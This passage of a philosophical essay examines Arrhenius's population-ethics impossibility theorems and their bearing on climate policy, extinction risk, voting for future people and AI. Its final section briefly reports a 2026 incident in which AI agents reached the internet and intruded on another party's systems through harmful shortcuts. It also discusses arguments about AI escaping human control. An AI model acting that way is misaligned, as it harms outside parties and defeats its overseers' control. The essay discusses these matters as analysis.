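Carlson's escape is the most serious of these because it keeps every condition of the sixth theorem, but the break it needs is hard to believe. Arrhenius counts the loss of a minute or two as a slight change, and an excellent life of eighty years contains about 42 million minutes. If we remove them one at a time, the higher number must fall at some minute, and that single minute must be worth more than any amount of mild pleasure for any number of people.

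Carlson has two replies. The first is that an excellent life may need many kinds of goods together, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, and adding a missing kind might never be a slight improvement. The second is that if small steps always add up, then enough seconds of mild pleasure, with nothing else in the life, would be at least as good as the best life you can imagine, which is also hard to believe.

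### Imprecise and incomplete rankings

Parfit spent his last years on a different solution. Being a doctor might be neither better nor worse for you than being a writer, and also neither better nor worse than being a slightly less successful writer. Parfit calls such careers imprecisely equally good. This relation is not transitive, because being the more successful writer is better than being the less successful one.

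If each population in a series is larger than the one before, has a slightly lower quality of life, and is only imprecisely as good as the one before, it doesn't follow that the last population is better than the first.

Parfit first thought that the imprecision came from differences in population size. Arrhenius tried to persuade him that it was more likely to come from conflicts between values, such as the quality of the best things in life and the quantity of welfare. Both were due to publish in the same journal issue. Parfit switched to the second view at the last minute, so Arrhenius's paper appeared with criticisms of a position Parfit had given up.

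In his 2022 chapter, Arrhenius argues that the revised view works only if the best things in life disappear along the series, and they need not. Someone could have sixty splendid years followed by twenty years of horrible suffering, and this life might be barely worth living overall. Parfit mentioned a population of such lives, which he called Roller-Coaster Z, but left it aside. If the view can't rule out that Roller-Coaster Z is better than a small excellent population, it also can't rule out that a population of drab lives is better than the small one. This is because we can make the drab lives slightly better overall than the roller-coaster lives, and Egalitarian Dominance then implies that the drab population is better than Roller-Coaster Z.

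The view also has trouble with Non-Elitism. Even if a slight loss for one best-off person and an equal or larger gain for one worse-off person were only imprecisely comparable, it would be strange if that were still true when a million people gained. Parfit conceded that one of the claims he needed "would not be in itself plausible", but thought it easier to accept than the Repugnant Conclusion. That is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't show that this claim is the easiest one to accept.

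Another version of the critical-level view uses a range of critical levels and ranks one population above another only if it is better at every level in the range. If the range runs from 0 to 20, ten people at 100 and two thousand people at 1 are incomparable, because the larger population is better at 0 and worse at 20. The view therefore doesn't rank the larger population as better. But Arrhenius finds it unsatisfactory if no population of excellent lives, however large, is at least as good as every population of lives barely worth living.

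The sixth theorem doesn't assume that all populations are comparable. Its conditions require some populations to be at least as good as others, so anyone who calls those populations incomparable has rejected a condition. Appealing to vagueness doesn't help much either. It may be unclear exactly where a series of small changes stops making things better, but each way of making "better" precise gives a definite ranking, and the theorem applies to every such ranking.

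### Giving up transitivity

Larry Temkin denies that "better than" is transitive. In his view, different considerations can matter in different comparisons, so A can be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. The proofs of the theorems chain comparisons, so they fail if he is right. Temkin used an example like the one with the three groups to argue that the person-affecting restriction leads to such cycles. Arrhenius thinks the cycle in that example is plainly counterintuitive, since the three outcomes seem equally good. He adds that cycles of value easily turn into moral dilemmas.

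In Arrhenius's thesis, a chapter on the move from axiology to morality contains two theorems about choice. Carlson explains that they are meant to show that an agent can be in a situation where she cannot avoid choosing wrongly. The numbers from the three-line proof can illustrate how this works. Suppose that these are the only options:

| Option | Lives |
|---|---|
| P | 10 at 100 |
| Q | 10 at 101 and 990 at 1 |
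| R | 1,000 at 2 |
| S | 1,000 at 3 |

1. Choosing R is wrong, because we could choose S, where the same number of people are all better off.
2. If choosing R is wrong, so is choosing Q, which is much less equal.
3. If choosing Q is wrong, so is choosing P, because Q makes the original people better off and adds only lives worth living.
4. If choosing P is wrong, so is choosing S, because S replaces excellent lives with lives barely worth living.

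Every option is therefore forbidden. The argument contains no claim that one option is better than another, so denying that "better than" is transitive does not block it.

Someone who agrees with Temkin can still reject the second step. R is wrong because S is available, and it isn't obvious that this counts against Q, whose best-off people are much better off than anyone in S. Carlson attacks the same condition. If we could either raise many people to an excellent level or raise even more people by a tiny amount, it may be wrong to choose the tiny gains and right to choose the excellent lives. So Arrhenius has not refuted Temkin, but he has shown that Temkin must give up a condition about choice as well as transitivity, or accept that sometimes everything we can do is wrong.

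### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

Arrhenius wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Repugnant Conclusion with Jesper Ryberg and Torbjörn Tännsjö. Academia Europaea dates it to 2006, with an update in 2010. The entry surveys the main responses to the conclusion, including accepting it. Tännsjö accepts it, as do Nils Holtug and Michael Huemer, who argue that the alternatives are no better. Carlson finds acceptance very implausible.

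In 2021, twenty-nine philosophers, economists and other researchers published a joint paper, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* Tännsjö, Broome and Tim Campbell, who edited the Oxford handbook with Arrhenius, signed it, but Arrhenius did not. The signatories agreed that an adequate theory of population ethics does not have to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. They did not agree on whether the conclusion is true or which theory is correct. A signatory can still count the conclusion as a reason against a theory, as long as other reasons could outweigh it.

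The encyclopedia entry describes a puzzle and its possible solutions, while the joint paper takes a position on how to judge them. That position conflicts with those of Arrhenius's theorems that make avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion an adequacy condition. Two of the signatories, Budolfson and Spears (2022), also stress in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* that formal proofs rule out avoiding the conclusion without giving something else up.

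Some theories that avoid the Repugnant Conclusion have similar implications when other people already exist. Suppose there are a million people with neutral lives. On the average view, adding ten people at welfare level 100 raises the average to about 0.001, while adding two thousand people at level 1 raises it to about 0.002. The average view therefore ranks adding the two thousand people above adding the ten with excellent lives.

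This makes the signatories' position reasonable, but it doesn't settle the sixth theorem. The corresponding way out of that theorem is to accept something close to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and the 2021 agreement covers only Parfit's original conclusion.

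## Climate policy, human extinction, future voters and AI

Governments can't wait for philosophers to agree on a way out of the theorem, and Arrhenius was writing about practical choices before he finished his thesis. In *Future Generations and Interpersonal Compensations* (1995), Arrhenius and Bykvist use five stories to show what makes energy policy morally difficult. In one, radiation from a uranium mine gives cancer to a few people nearby, while the nuclear power makes a huge number of consumers slightly better off. If a hundred people each lose 80 units of welfare and a million consumers each gain 0.01, the gains come to 10,000 and the losses to 8,000, so the mine is worth having on the total view. Arrhenius and Bykvist ask whether small gains to many people can compensate for large losses to a few.

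Another of their stories raises the issue of discounting, which means giving future welfare less weight for each year of delay. At 3 per cent a year, about 370 deaths two hundred years from now would count as much as one death today.

### Climate risk and population size

In a 2015 talk at the Carnegie Council in New York, published as *Climate Change, Risk, and Population Ethics* (2018), Arrhenius criticised the carbon budget of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. The budget gave the world a better than two-thirds chance of keeping warming below two degrees. Arrhenius objected that this ignores how bad the remaining cases could be. Even unlikely disasters can justify precautions, which is why ships carry lifeboats. He wanted policymakers to compare policies by their expected value, weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability.

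He took his main figures from work by the climate scientist Johan Rockström and colleagues. On the assumptions behind an earlier IPCC report, greenhouse gas concentrations of 450 parts per million carried a 1.8 per cent risk of six degrees of warming or more. If 1.8 per cent of flights had serious accidents, there would be about 1,500 accidents a day, compared with about 30 a year in reality. The comparison leaves out the cost of reducing the risk, which an expected-value calculation has to include.

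Arrhenius made the same argument in his 2026 lecture in Lund, where he also denied that frightening people stops them from acting. He cited a survey of around 9,000 people in 14 countries. According to the Institute for Futures Studies, 3 per cent of the most worried had low support for climate measures, compared with 41 per cent of the least worried. This shows that worry and support are correlated, but not that making people more worried would increase their support.

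Climate change will also affect how many people ever live, and Arrhenius complains that policymakers almost universally ignore this. Perhaps this is because people think adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. Arrhenius doubts that many people believe this about miserable lives, but thinks they may well believe it about lives worth living. Suppose, though, that we can add either a group of people with excellent lives or an equally large group whose lives are barely worth living. If both additions are neutral, the two results are equally good, but surely the first is better. So we can't treat population size as irrelevant.

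From 2018 to 2023, Arrhenius led a research programme on these questions with Krister Bykvist and Göran Duus-Otterström. The programme brought together more than 40 researchers, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2023).

### Does climate policy depend on population ethics?

The IPCC wrote in its Fifth Assessment Report that the choice between total and average well-being would make a great difference to its conclusions. In the 2015 talk, Arrhenius said the IPCC was "certainly right about this". He later became less sure. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears argue in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* (2021) that we may already know enough to make good choices.

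Competing axiologies may favour the same policy. Suppose we invest in the education and social status of young women in developing countries. Their lives improve, and average welfare rises. Some women choose to have fewer children, which is a loss on the total view. But if the resulting drop in emissions makes a catastrophe less likely, the expected number of good lives in later centuries could rise by more than the number lost in this one. The total and average views would then both favour the investment.

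The example assumes consequences that, as the chapter admits, social science cannot establish. Agreement about the best policy may not be enough either. A politician who has to compromise needs to know how much worse it is to cut emissions by 95 per cent than by 100, and the total and average views can disagree about that.

The chapter's other argument is that real policies affect a limited number of people. Suppose the value of a population is its average welfare multiplied by some function *g*(*n*) of its size *n*. On the total view, *g*(*n*) is simply *n*. We could keep *g*(*n*) = *n* up to a size such as 10<sup>80</sup> people (roughly the number of atoms in the universe) and let *g* level off beyond it. Every practical choice would then be the same as on the total view, but the Repugnant Conclusion would be false, because beyond that size extra people could no longer make up for a large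 fall in average welfare.

Arrhenius and colleagues acknowledge a problem with this. Suppose excellent lives are a hundred times better than lives barely worth living, and the limit is 10<sup>58</sup> people, which is Nick Bostrom's estimate of how many simulated human lives the universe's energy could support. Then any population of up to 10<sup>56</sup> people with excellent lives is no better than some population within the limit whose lives are barely worth living. Most people who dislike the original conclusion would find this repugnant too.

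A lower limit on how many people can exist helps more. In the earlier illustration, the sixth theorem's proof required about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> people to lower one excellent life by small steps, which is impossible if at most ten trillion people can exist. But even with that limit, the total view would rank slightly more than a trillion drab lives above ten billion excellent ones.

According to an appendix in the page proofs, if *g* is infinitely smooth, the rule must be the total view at every population size. This is a mathematical mistake, because an infinitely smooth function can follow a straight line up to some point and then bend away from it. The argument works only if *g* is analytic, a stronger property that is harder to defend as a moral requirement.

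### Extinction and the choice of axiology

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations, or even the most important one, in deciding what to do now. Many longtermists give priority to reducing existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The case for this priority depends heavily on which population axiology one accepts.

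Suppose an act lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, and ten trillion people will live at welfare level 10 if humanity survives. The act adds ten million future lives in expectation. Their value differs from view to view:

| View | Expected value of the future lives |
|---|---|
| Total view | 100 million |
| Critical level of 5 | 50 million |
| Critical level of 15 | −50 million |
| Range of critical levels from 0 to 20 | incomparable with doing nothing |
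| Only present people count | 0 |

Even on the last view, the act has some value, because it saves an expected 8,000 of the eight billion people alive. With a critical level of 15, the future people count against preventing extinction, even though all their lives are worth living. If those lives were at level 100, the value would be 850 million. So someone who holds the critical-level view can still be a longtermist, but needs to be confident that future lives will be very good.

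On the average view, whether adding the ten trillion people is good depends on how well people have lived so far. If 100 billion people have lived at an average of 5, adding the ten trillion raises the average to about 9.95. If the average so far is 12, adding them lowers it to about 10.02, so the average view counts their existence as a loss.

These figures show what each axiology implies, but Arrhenius's own remarks are more modest and don't amount to a recommendation. In the 2015 talk he called extinction an unlikely outcome that we have to take into account. In Lund he said that "most people who will ever exist will live in the future" and that we can affect their prospects enormously. Longtermists start from the same premise, but it doesn't imply that preventing extinction should come first. The impossibility theorems don't settle the matter either, since they don't show which condition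 to reject.

In the 2021 chapter, Arrhenius and colleagues are somewhat sceptical of spending only on preventing extinction. They suggest that extra money for projects such as asteroid deflection may do little compared with economic growth, technological progress and human development, which could make war and pandemics less dangerous. If so, the total and average views would both favour investing in development. They offer this only as a possibility, and technological progress can also create new ways for humanity to destroy itself.

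Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden reach a related conclusion in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025). They give future people the same weight as present people and use standard models of population growth. In these models, some other interventions have lasting benefits large enough to make them at least as cost-effective as reducing extinction risk. For example, if the population growth rate doesn't depend on population size, saving 1 per cent of people today means 1 per cent more people at every later date. In expected numbers, that is as good as lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Because the argument gives full weight to the far future, it is a more interesting challenge to longtermists than the usual complaint that they care too much about it.

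### Uncertainty doesn't remove the theorem

Extinction is a matter of probabilities, while the conditions in Arrhenius's theorems compare populations that are certain to exist. In *Population Ethics under Risk*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2019) argue that the contradictions remain when we rank risky prospects instead.

They first extend the standard views by multiplying the value of each possible population by its probability and adding up the results. This creates new problems. On the total view, ten people at level 100 have a value of 1,000. Compare a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of ten people at −100 and a 1 per cent chance of 200,000 people at level 1. Its expected value is −990 + 2,000 = 1,010, so the gamble is better, even though it will almost certainly produce only tormented people. With enough people at level 1, the gamble remains better however close the chance of torment is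 to certainty.

The average view has a similar problem. A gamble with a 1 per cent chance of everyone living at level 10,000, and otherwise a huge population at level 1, has an expected value of 100.99. On this view, it is therefore better than a guaranteed population at level 100. A limit on how good a life can be would avoid this.

Arrhenius and Stefánsson admit that one could blame expected-value reasoning for such results, but their main argument doesn't need it. They use a simple theorem with three conditions. The first is Egalitarian Dominance. The second is that, for any population with lives worth living, some larger population at a slightly lower welfare level is at least as good. The third is that some excellent population is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare. If A is that excellent population, applying the second condition repeatedly leads to a vast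 population that is at least as good as A but has lives barely worth living. By Egalitarian Dominance, a population B of the same vast size, with everyone slightly better off but still barely above zero, is better still. So B is better than A, which contradicts the third condition.

Now the outcome also depends on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, population C will exist whatever we choose. If it lands tails, we get the population we chose. Arrhenius and Stefánsson add a dominance principle, under which one prospect is better than another if its outcome is at least as good however the coin lands, and better in at least one case. Every comparison between the populations then also holds between the corresponding gambles, so the same contradiction arises.

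This result follows almost automatically from the dominance principle. The best objection to the principle is that a gamble can be fairer than a certainty. If either of two equally large and happy groups could exist, many people would prefer to give each a chance instead of guaranteeing existence to one. Arrhenius and Stefánsson reply that the principle applies only when other things are equal, and that they are not equal if one option is fairer. This reply protects the principle, and it is hard to see how fairness would help with the coin toss, where every gamble has the same chances.

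### Future people and the right to vote

Future people also raise a problem for democracy, since today's decisions affect them but they can't vote. This is part of the democratic boundary problem, the question of who should have a say in a democratic decision. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius shows that the problem also arises among living people, using the example of the Barsebäck nuclear plant, which Sweden built just across the water from Copenhagen. The Danes had hardly any influence over its location, although they would probably have suffered most from a serious accident.

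Arrhenius defends the All Affected Principle, the view that people should have influence over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. The political theorist Frederick Whelan objects that we would first have to vote on who is affected, then on who may take part in that vote, and so on forever. Arrhenius answers that a theory of people's interests, rather than a vote, should settle who is affected, just as utilitarians don't vote on what well-being is.

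Robert Nozick imagines four men proposing to one woman, and asks whether all five should vote on whom she marries. They obviously should not. Arrhenius replies that influence need not mean a vote, and that her stake can justify a veto. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the principle hard to test. Until somebody specifies which interests count and what kind of influence they justify, a defender can adjust the details to fit almost any counterexample. Arrhenius agrees that both still need to be specified.

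Arrhenius mentioned future generations in his earlier *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, but set them aside. He returned to them in the opening paper of Roussos and Bowman's *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations Vol. 4* (2021), where he imagines guardian angels, like the one in his paper with Rabinowicz, voting on behalf of future people. Each vote is weighted by the difference in the person's welfare between the two options. If someone exists in only one option, the weight is the size of her welfare there, and her angel votes for that option if her life is good and against it if her life is bad.

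If everyone else also votes according to their interests, option A's margin of victory over option B is

(sum of everyone's welfare in A) − (sum of everyone's welfare in B).

This is exactly the total view. A thousand and one people at level 1 outvote ten people at level 100, by 1,001 to 1,000. Arrhenius says we can take this as a reason to reject this kind of representation or as a new reason to accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

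The angels could also demand a lot from the living. Suppose the act that lowers extinction risk by one in a million also reduces the welfare of each of eight billion living people by 0.01 units. Leaving aside their own chance of being saved, the living cast 80 million votes against it. If we scale the angels' votes by probability, the angels cast 100 million in favour and win.

All this assumes that existing can be better for a person than never existing. If it can't, people who exist in only one option have nothing at stake, and their angels have no reason to vote. The living would then decide almost everything, because most large decisions affect who will exist. So the ideal, which was meant to include future people in decisions, either lets them outvote us or gives most of them no say.

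### AI

Peter Eckersley applied the impossibility theorems to AI in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019). Many AI systems maximise a mathematical objective, which ranks outcomes from worst to best. He argued that if every such ranking of populations violates some strong moral intuition, systems that make high-stakes decisions about human lives shouldn't have such an objective. He suggested giving them uncertain objectives instead, so that a system might leave some outcomes unranked or assign probabilities to several rankings.

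Eckersley also proved lower limits on how uncertain such a system would have to be. The cycle in the sixth theorem, for example, contains four comparisons, and every consistent ranking must reject at least one. However a system divides its confidence among rankings, it must therefore give at least one of the comparisons a 25 per cent or greater chance of being wrong.

The sixth theorem still applies when objectives are uncertain, just as it does when rankings are incomplete or vague. The better reason for Eckersley's proposal is practical, since a system that detects a conflict between plausible rankings can ask a human before it acts, while one with a single fixed ranking has no such reason to stop.

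Researchers at the Institute for Futures Studies have taken quite different positions on AI. Arrhenius is not an author of the three works below, and his being the institute's director is no evidence that he agrees with them. In *The Intelligence Explosion Revisited* (2018), Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg criticised Bostrom's argument that a machine might rapidly become far more intelligent than humans and escape their control. They distinguished intelligence, which has changed little in humans over recorded history, from the wider ability to solve problems with tools and technology, which has grown enormously. They expected machines to overtake humans in this wider ability gradually, so that human organisations could keep control. The paper is now mainly of historical interest because it predates AI agents that can do long stretches of work on their own.

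Jebari later wrote about extinction for the Institute's Mimir Center, which studies possible futures and topics of long-term importance. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) defend the idea that extinction risk is unusually high now but will fall permanently if humanity survives the next few centuries. Whether the risk falls matters a great deal for longtermism. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six. If it stayed that high, the risk over a thousand years would be 84 per cent, and humanity could expect only about five more centuries after this one. With ten billion births a century, that is 50 billion lives instead of ten trillion, and the one-in-a-million act would be worth 500,000 on the total view instead of 100 million.

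Jebari and Adler expect the risk to fall because they think a world system of governance will emerge. Strong global institutions that settle disputes between countries could be enough, without a single world state. Such institutions would make war between great powers less likely and ease the competition that leads states to develop dangerous technology carelessly. The Soviet Union, for example, had a vast bioweapons programme and accidentally released anthrax in 1979. Jebari and Adler think a race to build AI creates a similar danger, and that global institutions could also regulate AI more effectively.

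Such a system would plausibly lower the risk, but it is much less clear that we will get one. Jebari and Adler cite James Burnham, who argued in 1947 that nuclear weapons would lead to either the destruction of civilisation or a world empire. Neither has happened. They also cite Alexander Wendt, who thinks a world state is inevitable and guesses that it will take about 200 years. At Ord's level of risk, humanity would have about a 69 per cent chance of lasting that long. The paper also covers only extinction, so it leaves out the danger that a global government might become a permanent tyranny.

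In October 2026, Jason Tucker of the Institute and two co-authors criticised a UN panel's first brief, which was about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the incident, AI agents reached the internet and intruded on another party's systems. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the brief focuses on loss of control over AI and pays too little attention to the companies responsible. In their view, the system did not malfunction, because harmful shortcuts are to be expected when agents have a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and few enforced rules. They also criticise the brief for describing agents as if they had human motives, and they want more emphasis on legal liability.

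Tucker and colleagues are right that calling a model misaligned shouldn't excuse the company that built it. But many AI safety researchers use "misalignment" to mean something close to a system pursuing its goal through harmful shortcuts, so part of the dispute is about words. The panel did discuss liability, and pointed out that it can be hard to decide what counts as reasonable care with advanced AI. Tucker and colleagues think liability is already a sufficient basis for action. But a court judging whether a company was careless would need to know how its AI agents were likely to behave, which takes the kind of technical research they want the panel to emphasise less.
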